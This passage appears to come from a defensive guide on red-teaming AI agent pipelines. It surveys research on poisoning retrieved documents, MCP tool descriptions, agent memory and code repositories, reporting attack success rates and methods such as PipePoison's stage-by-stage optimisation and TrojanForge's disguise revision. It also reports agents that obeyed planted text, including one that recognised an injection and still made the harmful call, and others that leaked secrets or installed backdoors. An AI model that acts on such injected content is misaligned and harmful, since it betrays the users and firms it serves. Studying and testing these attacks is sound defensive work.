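The first two attacks failed about equally often. The software always retrieved the first text, but that text contained nothing false for the model to repeat. The software never retrieved the second text, so the test didn't measure how the model would have reacted to it.

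The 97% also comes from a test in which nearly all the retrieved text was poisoned. The attacker planted five texts and the software retrieved five passages, of which 4.8 on average were poison. The result therefore doesn't show much about how a model responds to one false document among four genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attack to one planted text per question, which takes less effort and is less conspicuous.

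Many current systems add a second filter, which these early tests lacked. The search first collects perhaps 100 candidates, and a second model, the reranker, picks the best five. The first search compares vectors that the software computed separately for question and passage. A reranker processes the two together, so it can detect that someone has attached a question to a passage where it doesn't belong. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured the difference on 500 questions with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024:

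| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit order | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Claim that the true answer is out of date | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False passage only | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Yang and colleagues trained the reranker only on ordinary documents, so it protected against older attacks without training on poisoned ones. They also attached the question to every candidate before scoring, which removed the advantage of texts that repeat it. An owner whose reranker lacks this step may see a smaller benefit. The last two rows show results for planted texts that the researchers tailored to score well with the reranker. With one planted document, the stronger version of this attack still succeeded on 58.6% of questions in this collection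 and 31.6% in another.

Two specialised defences did not stop the new attack either. RobustRAG, which derives an answer from each passage separately and combines the results, lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%. That isn't surprising, because about four of the five passages were poisoned and their answers would have outnumbered the fifth's. TrustRAG lowered the rate to 48.0%. RobustRAG took 25 minutes per 100 questions and TrustRAG took 17, compared with about three for the undefended system.

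These models are small, and a stronger one might be less likely to accept what it retrieves. But the search and the reranker choose the passages before the answering model receives them, so the results on retrieval should carry over to pipelines with stronger answering models.

The effect of a planted document is less clear when an agent writes its own searches, as the valve buyer's collector does. According to *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), an attack that succeeds on one search may still fail over the whole task, because the agent can search again with different words and find something else. *FORGE* (2026) identifies the opposite effect in agents that write long research reports, where a single misleading document found early can shape later questions, which then bring in more poisoned evidence. Testers should therefore record which search first returned the planted document and what the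 agent searched for next. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines security agents that treat public write-ups as guidance, so that a false write-up can alter what they do as well as what they write.

### Tool descriptions

When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an explanation of its parameters. The software copies all of this into the model's input, so a planted instruction can take effect even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. If the description of a shipping-quote tool contained a false rule about payments, the payments agent might apply that rule when it used the firm's genuine payment tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that such text can be invisible in the interface a human reviewer sees.

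*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions, built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 cases pairs an ordinary user request with an added tool whose description tells the agent to misuse one of the server's legitimate tools. The attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average over 20 model settings, and in 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Models that were better at following instructions seemed more vulnerable. For example, switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

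Wang and colleagues used real servers but did not run any harmful calls. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would have done what the attacker wanted. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as a failure because they considered it no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of failures, though most pipeline owners would not consider them safe.

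All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a similar test in which the tools executed. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks (the software libraries that connect a model to its tools), and gave each agent access to a file with a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 scored runs, or 22.9%. The models differed enormously:

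| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so an owner can't assume that an upgrade helps. The frameworks added little protection. None of the 12 inspected tool descriptions for planted instructions, and attacks on nine of them succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time.

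The 2,113 runs counted as successful involved different degrees of harm. In 255 of them, the planted secret reached the researchers' server. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the only evidence is that the agent issued a harmful call, often to a dummy tool that could not send anything. Testers also can't rely on the agent's commentary, because in four of its ten failures Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

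Better models may not help much if the attacker controls which tools an agent is offered. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measured how often agents called a malicious tool offered through WebMCP, which lets web pages provide tools to visiting agents. Attacks that relied on a persuasive description were mostly less successful against newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) than against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, the rate fell from 35% to 17%. In two conditions that relied only on the tool's presence, the attack still succeeded in 94% and 100% of trials.

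### Approved tools that change later

In a "rug pull", a tool's provider, or someone who has taken over the provider's account, changes a harmless tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that users may not notice the change because standard MCP clients typically do not fetch and verify the full definition again before each call. If the tool's name and version stay the same, nothing prompts the user to approve it again.

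Harmless changes are so common that a change alone is weak evidence of an attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover. Among servers that changed, at least half first changed within a day.

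The registry does not record tool definitions, the text that matters most to an agent, so this count misses changes to them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for overt poisoning of tool descriptions and found none. The scanner would miss disguised wording and servers that turn hostile later. Still, the attack seems much rarer in the public registry than in research papers.

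To test for a rug pull, the team can get a harmless tool approved, change its description or behaviour, and repeat the same tasks. They should record what the agents do and whether the client asks for approval again. *ProbeID* (2026) measured the effect of such a swap on 16 tasks by comparing each call with a replay on the genuine server. The swap corrupted 6.3% of calls (93 of 1,476) without an identity check and 1.7% with one.

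### Web pages, e-mails and tool results

Poisoned web pages, e-mails and tool results enter the agent's input while it is working and tend to take effect immediately. In the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, 52 of the 57 prompt-injection attacks activate when the agent processes the attacker's content. Whether the agent follows the planted text depends partly on the text's position, apparent authority and closeness to the current task. The best measurements come from tool descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence about web pages and e-mails.

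Fetched content usually arrives at the end of the input, just before the model chooses its next step, where earlier studies found planted text most effective. Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from the InjecAgent benchmark out of tool results and into tool descriptions, which come earlier in the input. The moved texts had a success rate of 0.1% against Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled and zero without it. Position may not be the only reason for the low rates, since the moved texts lacked instructions on when the agent should act on them, which texts written for descriptions included. A text that fails in one source may work in another, so testers need to write separate texts for each.

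Emphatic claims of authority seem to help an attacker less than a routine administrative reason. When Wang and colleagues put a label stressing importance in front of the planted text, the average success rate rose by only 2.0 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the label lowered the success rate of attacks that altered a parameter of a legitimate call, from 47.7% to 6.4%. Shaikh and Montaruli found that texts imitating the authority of the protocol succeeded in 3.3% of runs, while texts in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0%. The language and the pretext changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

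A planted rule is more likely to succeed when it is close to the user's task, because an agent has less reason to question a small change to something it was going to do anyway. In *MCPTox*, planted rules that altered a parameter, such as the recipient of an e-mail the user had asked for, succeeded in 46.7% of cases, compared with 26.7% for rules that required an unrelated extra step before the user's task.

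E-mail gives an attacker unusual control over the timing and context of a false message. A supplier, for example, knows when the firm expects an invoice and can reply in an existing thread about a real order. To find out which factor matters in its own pipeline, the red team can send the same false account number several times, changing one thing at a time. It might compare an unknown sender with a known supplier's test address, then compare putting the number in the first line with putting it after a long order history.

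### False facts without instructions

False-fact poisoning deserves its own test cases, because a defence against planted instructions, such as a filter that detects them, can have almost no effect on it. PoisonedRAG is an example of false-fact poisoning, since its planted texts only make false claims.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the explicit order succeeded more often than the plain false passage when there was no reranker, at 67.2% against 37.0%. With a reranker, the order succeeded in 2.4% of cases and the false passage in 27.6%. The other two collections show a similar gap, 4.8% against 25.2% and 10.4% against 34.4%. A red team that planted only orders would have reported that a pipeline with a reranker was nearly immune. The false passages probably did better with a reranker because it selects passages that answer the question, even if the answer is false.

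Statistical filters are also unreliable at catching well-written falsehoods. One common method measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that machine-made poison reads oddly. Yang and colleagues' false passages had a higher average perplexity than genuine ones, 55 against 32, but the ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would have missed many false passages or rejected many genuine ones.

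Comparing the claim with a genuine source can help, as it did in Zscaler's test with the imitation DeBank site. But counting the passages for and against the claim is not enough, because five planted texts will agree with one another. The red team should therefore test each false fact under three conditions: with the genuine record in the input, without it, and with the genuine record outnumbered by planted copies.

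The cleanest test item is a copy of a real record with one field altered. In the valve pipeline, the testers might take a genuine quotation, change only the delivery date, and run the same order with both versions. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs comes from that field. The testers have to look for that difference in the final order or the payment ledger, because an agent that uses a false date is still following its instructions, so its behaviour will look normal.

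A falsehood can also spread between agents without any instruction to pass it on. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) put one manipulated agent into a group chat with unaltered ones. It argued for false claims with invented evidence, and the other agents increasingly adopted them. The researchers had altered the manipulated agent's parameters, which an outside supplier could not do, but the unaltered agents received only ordinary messages, much as the valve buyer's analyst receives the extractor's summary.

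### When a failed attack is not a defence

Each kind of source tests a different part of the pipeline, and each has its own way of failing to deliver the poison.

| Source | What the test mainly reveals | How delivery can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Whether the search lets false passages in, and whether the model believes them over genuine ones | The passage ranks below the cut-off |
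| Web page | Whether the agent obeys or believes a stranger's text | The agent never opens the page, or the software removes the planted part |
| E-mail | Whether a plausible message at the right moment changes an action | A spam filter removes it, or the agent reads only the subject line |
| Tool description | Whether one tool's text can change how the agent uses the others | The client rejects the tool or keeps an old copy of its description |
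| Tool result | Whether the agent checks an answer it asked for | The agent never calls the tool |

People often make the mistake of counting every such case as an attack that the model resisted. When Yang and colleagues tested with a reranker, almost none of the passages that reached the model contained the explicit order. The 2.4% is therefore almost no evidence of whether Llama 3 would follow such an order, and the test without a reranker suggests that it would. The reranker provided the protection, and an owner who later replaced it might lose that protection without knowing it had existed.

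Shaikh and Montaruli's results contain a similar case. Attacks on the framework Pydantic AI succeeded in 16.6% of runs, below the usual 23% to 26%. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the poisoned tool reused the name of a legitimate one. The poisoned tool therefore never loaded in 250 runs, but those runs were counted as resistant. Without them, attacks succeeded in 123 of 492 runs (25.0%), about the same rate as for the other frameworks. The refusal is an obstacle, but an attacker could get around it by choosing another name.

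Testers can avoid the error by saving the exact input that the model received and searching it for the planted item's mark. They should report how often the poison arrived, how often it worked once it arrived, and which component stopped it when it failed. If the poison never arrived, they can place it directly in the input and rerun the task, labelling the result as a test of the model alone.

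## Poisoning memory and code repositories

Poisoned data that an agent saves to memory may not take effect until a later session, and harmful code in a repository may sit unused until a task runs it. If a test ends after the first session, both attacks would appear to have failed.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured how much a one-session test can miss. They hid instructions in documents containing quiz questions. Each instruction asked the agent to remember a rule for later, such as adding an outsider to every new calendar event. With the coding agent Claude Code running the model Qwen3-Max, the attack leaked data in 6.4% of the sessions in which the agent read the document. The rate in later sessions was 70%, but this seems to cover only sessions that began with the rule already in memory. If so, because the agent saved the rule in 61.7% of attempts,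 about 43% of attempts would succeed overall, nearly seven times the one-session rate.

### The three stages of memory poisoning

For stored poison to do harm, an agent must write it to memory, the software must retrieve it in a later session, and an agent must then act on it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product of three conditional chances:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

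Suppose an agent saves the poisoned content 60% of the time, the memory software later retrieves the saved note 50% of the time, and the agent acts on a retrieved note 40% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 40 fail because no agent saves the content, 30 because the software never retrieves the note, and 18 because the agent ignores it, so 12 succeed. A tester who records only the successes can't tell which stage stopped the other 88. The owner needs to know, because each stage depends on different components. If the firm switched to memory software that loads every note into every session, the retrieval rate would rise to 100% and the attack would succeed 24% of the time, with no change to the model.

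In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that succeeded about equally often but usually failed at different stages. After each session, they searched the assistant's memory for the planted content or a paraphrase of it, then ran a related task in a new session. A direct order to save something reached memory in 18% of cases and changed later behavior in 44% of those cases. An order that took effect only after the user gave a routine reply reached memory in 68% of cases but changed later behavior in only 14% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives overall success rates of about 8% and 9%.

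Testers also need to know what causes the agent to write. Dash and colleagues identify four routes into memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent judges that the planted content qualifies.
- The conversation gets too long or the session ends, and a model summarises it into memory, a step known as compaction.
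- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

A short test will probably never reach the last two. Testers need to run some sessions long enough to trigger compaction, and let the agent finish whole tasks so that it has procedures to save.

An agent's memory software can matter as much as its model. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in OpenClaw and in HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. On OpenClaw, planted content reached memory in 34% of cases and then changed later behavior in 17%. On HERMES, the figures were 67% and 65%. HERMES saves more freely and loads saved memories into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent calls a search tool. The gap was widest for false facts without instructions, which reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES.

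*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages separately on newer models. The table shows its results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In these tests, a separate program managed the memory, and the later task was on a related subject. Each percentage is calculated only from the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on |
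|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |

Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's protection came from the first stage. Sonnet might offer much less protection in a pipeline where another agent writes the notes, since it acted on 60% of the false memories it was given. A test that always ran the three stages in sequence would hardly have revealed this, because Sonnet saved too few false memories to measure the later stages. The researchers therefore put the false memories directly into the store before testing retrieval and use.

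The attack rarely works unless the later task is related to the false memory. When the task was unrelated, the software retrieved the memory in only 13% to 18% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

### From AgentPoison to PipePoison

Early memory attacks assumed more access than a supplier would have. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, inserted entries directly into an agent's memory or document collection. This is a reasonable way to study what poison does once it is stored, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get it stored. MINJA, a 2025 attack by Shen Dong and colleagues, removed the need for direct access. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to generate and save false records itself. The victim must then draw on the same memory, as might happen in a hospital where all staff share one assistant.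 A supplier who can only publish a web page or send an e-mail can neither edit the memory directly nor query the agent as a user.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents PipePoison, an automated attack for this weaker attacker. The attacker cannot query the victim's system or see its memory, and knows only the goal and the general subject of the future task.

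The same planted text has to pass all three stages, and a change that helps with one can hurt another. To make a note easy to retrieve, an attacker adds words likely to appear in future searches. Those words make the false claim less prominent, so the memory software is more likely to leave it out. Across four earlier attacks and four memory systems, Zang and colleagues found that tuning for retrieval cut the share of claims that reached memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing stage also interferes with retrieval, because the software usually summarises or rewrites what it saves and can lose words that would have matched a search. The software retrieved 93.1% of the planted texts when the researchers stored them unchanged, but only 77.9% after it rewrote them.

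PipePoison deals with this by running each draft through all three stages on the attacker's own copies of likely target systems. It calculates how much is lost at each stage and revises only the part of the text that serves the stage with the largest loss. If w, r and u are the scores for writing, retrieval and use, the losses are:

- writing: 1 − w
- retrieval: w × (1 − r)
- use: w × r × (1 − u)

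With the rates from the earlier example, the losses are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18, which match the shares of attempts that failed at each stage. PipePoison would therefore work on writing first, even though use has the lowest score, because improving a later stage can't help text that never gets stored. In one comparison, a version that worked on the lowest-scoring stage succeeded in 52% of attempts, against 73% for the full method. A red team can use the same calculation to decide which part of a failed attack to revise.

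The main test used 300 tasks and covered 12 systems, pairing each of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI Agents) with each of four memory systems (LangMem, LlamaIndex Memory, Mem0 and ReMe). All 12 ran GPT-5.4. Each memory held 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers to the test questions, and the software retrieved five entries at a time. Zang and colleagues compared PipePoison with six earlier attacks. They had to adapt two of these, MINJA and ER-MIA, so that the poison arrived in outside content.

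| Attack | False claim saved | Related memory retrieved | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| MINJA (adapted) | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| ER-MIA (adapted) | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% |
| Zombie | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |

Without poison, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases, so the poison explains almost all of the effect. The ranking is less certain because Zang and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, got higher success rates with their attack, Sleeper, in most of their own tests on related tasks.

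These columns can't be multiplied, because each gives a share of all attempts. The retrieval column also counts any memory that came from the planted text, even one that had lost the false claim. Most of the gap between MINJA's 87.6% and 48.2% comes from the writing stage, since only 58.3% of attempts left the false claim in memory, though Zang and colleagues cite the gap as evidence that agents do not always use what they retrieve.

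PipePoison also worked on systems the attacker had no copy of. It still succeeded in 58% to 64% of attempts when the agent framework, memory system, language model and embedding model (which turns text into vectors for searching) differed from those used to develop the poisoned text.

### Nearly empty memories and direct access

A common objection to this research is that the agents' memories are unrealistically empty, and an agent is bound to retrieve poison if its memory contains nothing else. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection by repeating MINJA on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attack tries to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another. MINJA's inventors had reported success rates above 70% on most datasets.

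With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With six genuine entries in memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rate fell to about 7%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 53% to zero. When the software retrieved ten memories at a time instead of three, the rates rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

A large store of genuine memories weakens some attacks a great deal, but an owner shouldn't count on it as a defence. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack they tested would struggle against a real hospital system with millions of records, but the PipePoison results make that look too optimistic. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of genuine memories from 1,000 to 3,000, PipePoison's success rate fell only from 67%–73% to 59%–69%. Even the adapted MINJA reached 48% with 1,000 genuine entries.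 One likely reason for the difference is that the hospital agent compared questions letter by letter, which favoured genuine entries containing only the right patient's number. PipePoison was also trained against a store full of competing memories.

Another objection is that many studies make the writing stage too easy for the attacker. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, point out that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. Simply deleting duplicates would prevent that.

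The evidence on whether outside content can get into memory is mixed. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the plain-text files of rules and preferences that coding agents read when they start work. In early trials with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, they could not easily get outside content written into these files, so they planted the poison directly. Pulipaka and colleagues found it much easier to get false content into the memory of chat assistants. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs they tried to plant. They had optimised their text to be saved, and an assistant's list of facts about its user is probably less protected than a file of rules.

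Direct planting is sometimes realistic, though. Gadgil and colleagues note that developers often copy such rule files from public repositories, adopting every instruction in them. In a pipeline, poison may also reach an agent through a tool or another agent. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, recorded higher rates of corrupted answers when poison entered memory this way than when it came from the user.

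### Code repositories

A coding agent reads, edits and runs code, so a poisoned repository can do damage without misleading the agent. For example, a planted function might run when the agent runs a project's tests. The valve buyer would face this risk if it used a coding agent to maintain its extractor and the extractor relied on a public library to read invoices.

In *Trojan Horse* (October 2026), Yang, Hou and colleagues present TrojanForge as the first fully automated system for poisoning repositories. They took 136 public repositories in nine programming languages and had a model write a development task for each, based on the project's real issues and commits. TrojanForge first has the target agent perform the task on a clean copy of the repository, to find out which parts of the code the task uses. A reviewing model then ranks those parts by how suspicious they look, and TrojanForge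 picks the least suspicious. It plants the harmful code there, runs the task and, if the agent notices, revises the disguise based on the reasons the agent gave. Disguises that work go into a library for use on other repositories. Ordinary code checks dummy secrets and test files to determine whether the harm occurred.

The researchers tested OpenClaw with the model GLM-5.2, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.6-Luna, and a DeepSeek agent with V4-Flash. The table gives the share of repositories in which TrojanForge eventually succeeded.

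| Harm | DeepSeek agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out secret data | 76% | 45% | 41% | 61% | 56% |
| Destroying files | 44% | 85% | 44% | 45% | 55% |
| Altering security-related values | 85% | 65% | 74% | 94% | 79% |
| Installing a backdoor | 94% | 97% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

Each attempt in this table is a series of trials on one repository, and it counts as a success if any trial succeeds. Across all harms and agents, TrojanForge succeeded on 384 of 536 attempts (71.6%), but this took 3,855 trials, about ten per success. The results therefore describe an attacker who can rehearse on the same agent the victim uses. An attacker who could publish only one version would do much worse. When the researchers planted code at a random place with a single disguise, the DeepSeek agent leaked data in 2.9% of repositories and never destroyed files.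 A red team that tested a coding agent this way would badly underestimate an attacker who can keep retrying.

TrojanBench, a benchmark built from the 384 successful repositories, tests whether the attacks still work on agents other than the one the attacker rehearsed on. When the repositories were replayed on other combinations of agent software and model, attacks that destroyed files worked in 63% of cases and attacks that sent out data in 59%, but backdoors in only 36%. Changing only the model moved the success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing only the software moved it by at most 9. The choice of model therefore matters more than the software for these attacks, though the comparison of OpenClaw and HERMES showed that this isn't always so for memory.

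Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four models compared across all the software, at 28% to 29%. Every repository in the benchmark had already fooled at least one agent, so such figures are useful for comparing agents but are little help in judging how dangerous a typical malicious repository is. The study also ran each task as soon as the harmful code was in place, so it doesn't show how long such code would survive later edits and human review, which the owner of a long-lived repository would have to test separately.

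### How long a delayed test must run

A delayed test is better measured in events than in days. It has to include a session in which an agent reads the poison, any compaction or saving that normally follows, some unrelated work, and a later task on the poisoned subject. Testers can schedule all of these in an afternoon on a copy of the pipeline.

If the team instead waits for ordinary work to trigger the poison, it can estimate how long that will take. Suppose a false note about a supplier is already in memory, one order in 20 concerns that supplier, and the agents act on the note in 40% of those orders. The poison then affects 2% of orders. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one effect, the test must cover 149 orders, since the chance of seeing none is then 0.98^149, or just under 5%. That would take about three working weeks at ten orders a day, or 15 weeks at two a day. This assumes that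 the orders are independent and that the note stays in memory.

To simulate weeks of use, the team can start with a copy whose memory already holds a realistic number of genuine notes, including some about the same suppliers. It then plants the poison and replays logged orders in their original order, each in a new session. It should move the system clock forward between sessions, because some memory systems give older notes less weight. In a test with such a system, Zang and colleagues found that PipePoison still succeeded in 57% to 66% of attempts after 100 later sessions on unrelated subjects, and in 49% to 59% when the later sessions produced memories on related subjects. A replay of only unrelated work would therefore exaggerate how well the poison lasts.

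The effect of a delay also varies by task. Huang and colleagues retested stored rules after zero, one, three and five harmless interactions. Success rates did not decline steadily, but after five interactions they were lower than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and task. The drop was 10 percentage points or less in five of the combinations. The largest drop was from 86.7% to 50.0%, for a form-filling rule on Claude Code. Measuring at several delays is more informative than measuring once at the end.

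Each measurement should start from its own copy of the saved state, because one test can change the result of the next. Gadgil and colleagues ran a test task, then a harmless session, then a similar test task, ten times per model. One planted rule was to add code that exposed a private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 60% of the first tasks and 100% of the second, apparently because it found the earlier code in the project and treated it as normal. When the rule was to install an outdated software package, its compliance fell from 80% to 10% because the package was already there. The team can save a snapshot after, say, 0, 5, 25 and 100 simulated sessions and run the test task on a fresh copy of each. It should do the same with a sequence that is identical except that it contains no poison.

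### Showing that memory is clean

An agent that refuses to follow a poisoned note may still leave it in place. In the repeated tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 never added the code that exposed the key, but the rule was still in the file after every run. A weaker model using the same files later might follow it. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package either, but in one case it copied the installation rule into the workspace's most trusted file. The team's search therefore has to include the agents' rule files and any code the agents wrote during the test.

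Memory software rewrites what it saves, so searching for the original wording can miss a planted entry. Dash and colleagues used a second model to judge whether a stored entry had the same meaning as the planted one, and checked a sample of its decisions by hand. A model's general impression of an entry is much less reliable. Sunil and colleagues tried a filter in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, helped score how far each new entry could be trusted. The filter gave the maximum score to all 82 entries it let into memory, and 54 of them were poison.

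Restoring the pre-test snapshot avoids these difficulties, and the team can confirm the result by comparing memory with the snapshot entry by entry. If the pipeline records where each note came from, the person reviewing genuine notes before they are added back can start with those written after the agents encountered the poison. The team can then run tasks on the poisoned subject and compare the results with the clean baseline. If 59 such tasks show no effect, the team can be about 95% confident that any remaining poison affects fewer than one in 20 such tasks, though behavior alone can't show that the rate is zero.

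## Choosing between fixed attacks, automated attackers and human attackers

A red team can take its attacks from a fixed list, have a program write and revise them, or ask people to invent them. A fixed list costs almost nothing to run, and its results are easy to compare from month to month. Its main weakness is that the model's developers may have trained against the same texts. Programs and people can produce adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the system or defence under test.

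### What a fixed list misses

In January 2025 CAISI published an exercise that measured the difference. It tested an agent in AgentDojo's simulated office, running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was among the best of its time at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest attack already available succeeded in only 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model in particular. The strongest of them succeeded in 81%. (These rates allow one attempt per case. Repetition raises them further, from 57% to 80% in another of CAISI's tests.)

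The red teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on other, held-out tasks. Someone who revises an attack fifty times against the same ten tasks may exploit a quirk of those ten, such as the wording of one e-mail. The attack would then succeed often on those tasks but fail on others. Because the 81% success rate comes from held-out tasks, it is a fair estimate of how often the attack would succeed on further office tasks of the same kind.

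CAISI also tried the new attacks in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, because held-out office tasks only test whether an attack works in the office setting. The attacks succeeded there too. Neither test shows how other models would respond. The valve buyer's red team could copy the method by developing attacks on past orders from half of the suppliers and measuring them on orders from the other half. It should choose its best attack before looking at the held-out results, because the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck.

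Fixed lists of attacks can make defences, as well as models, look more secure than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

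The attacks used known methods, adapted to each defence. An attacking program proposes several texts, scores them on the defended system and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. Two of the defences add markers or reminders to the input to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious tool calls. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

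These results show that the defences can be broken, but not what resources a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing, and when they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outside supplier would rarely have.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if any participant broke it. The result still shows that, at least in 2025, a program's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that people would fail too.

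### Two public competitions

The largest source of human attacks on agents is a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts led an agent to break its rules, and every model failed on at least one type of forbidden behavior.

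Attacks through outside data succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. A session can presumably contain many attempts, since only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). Participants chose which attacks to try in which setting, so some of the gap may come from the settings.

Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only attacks through outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Each attempt was one chat in which a participant tried a text on one model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

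Participants eventually succeeded in many scenarios, even though few of their attempts worked. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

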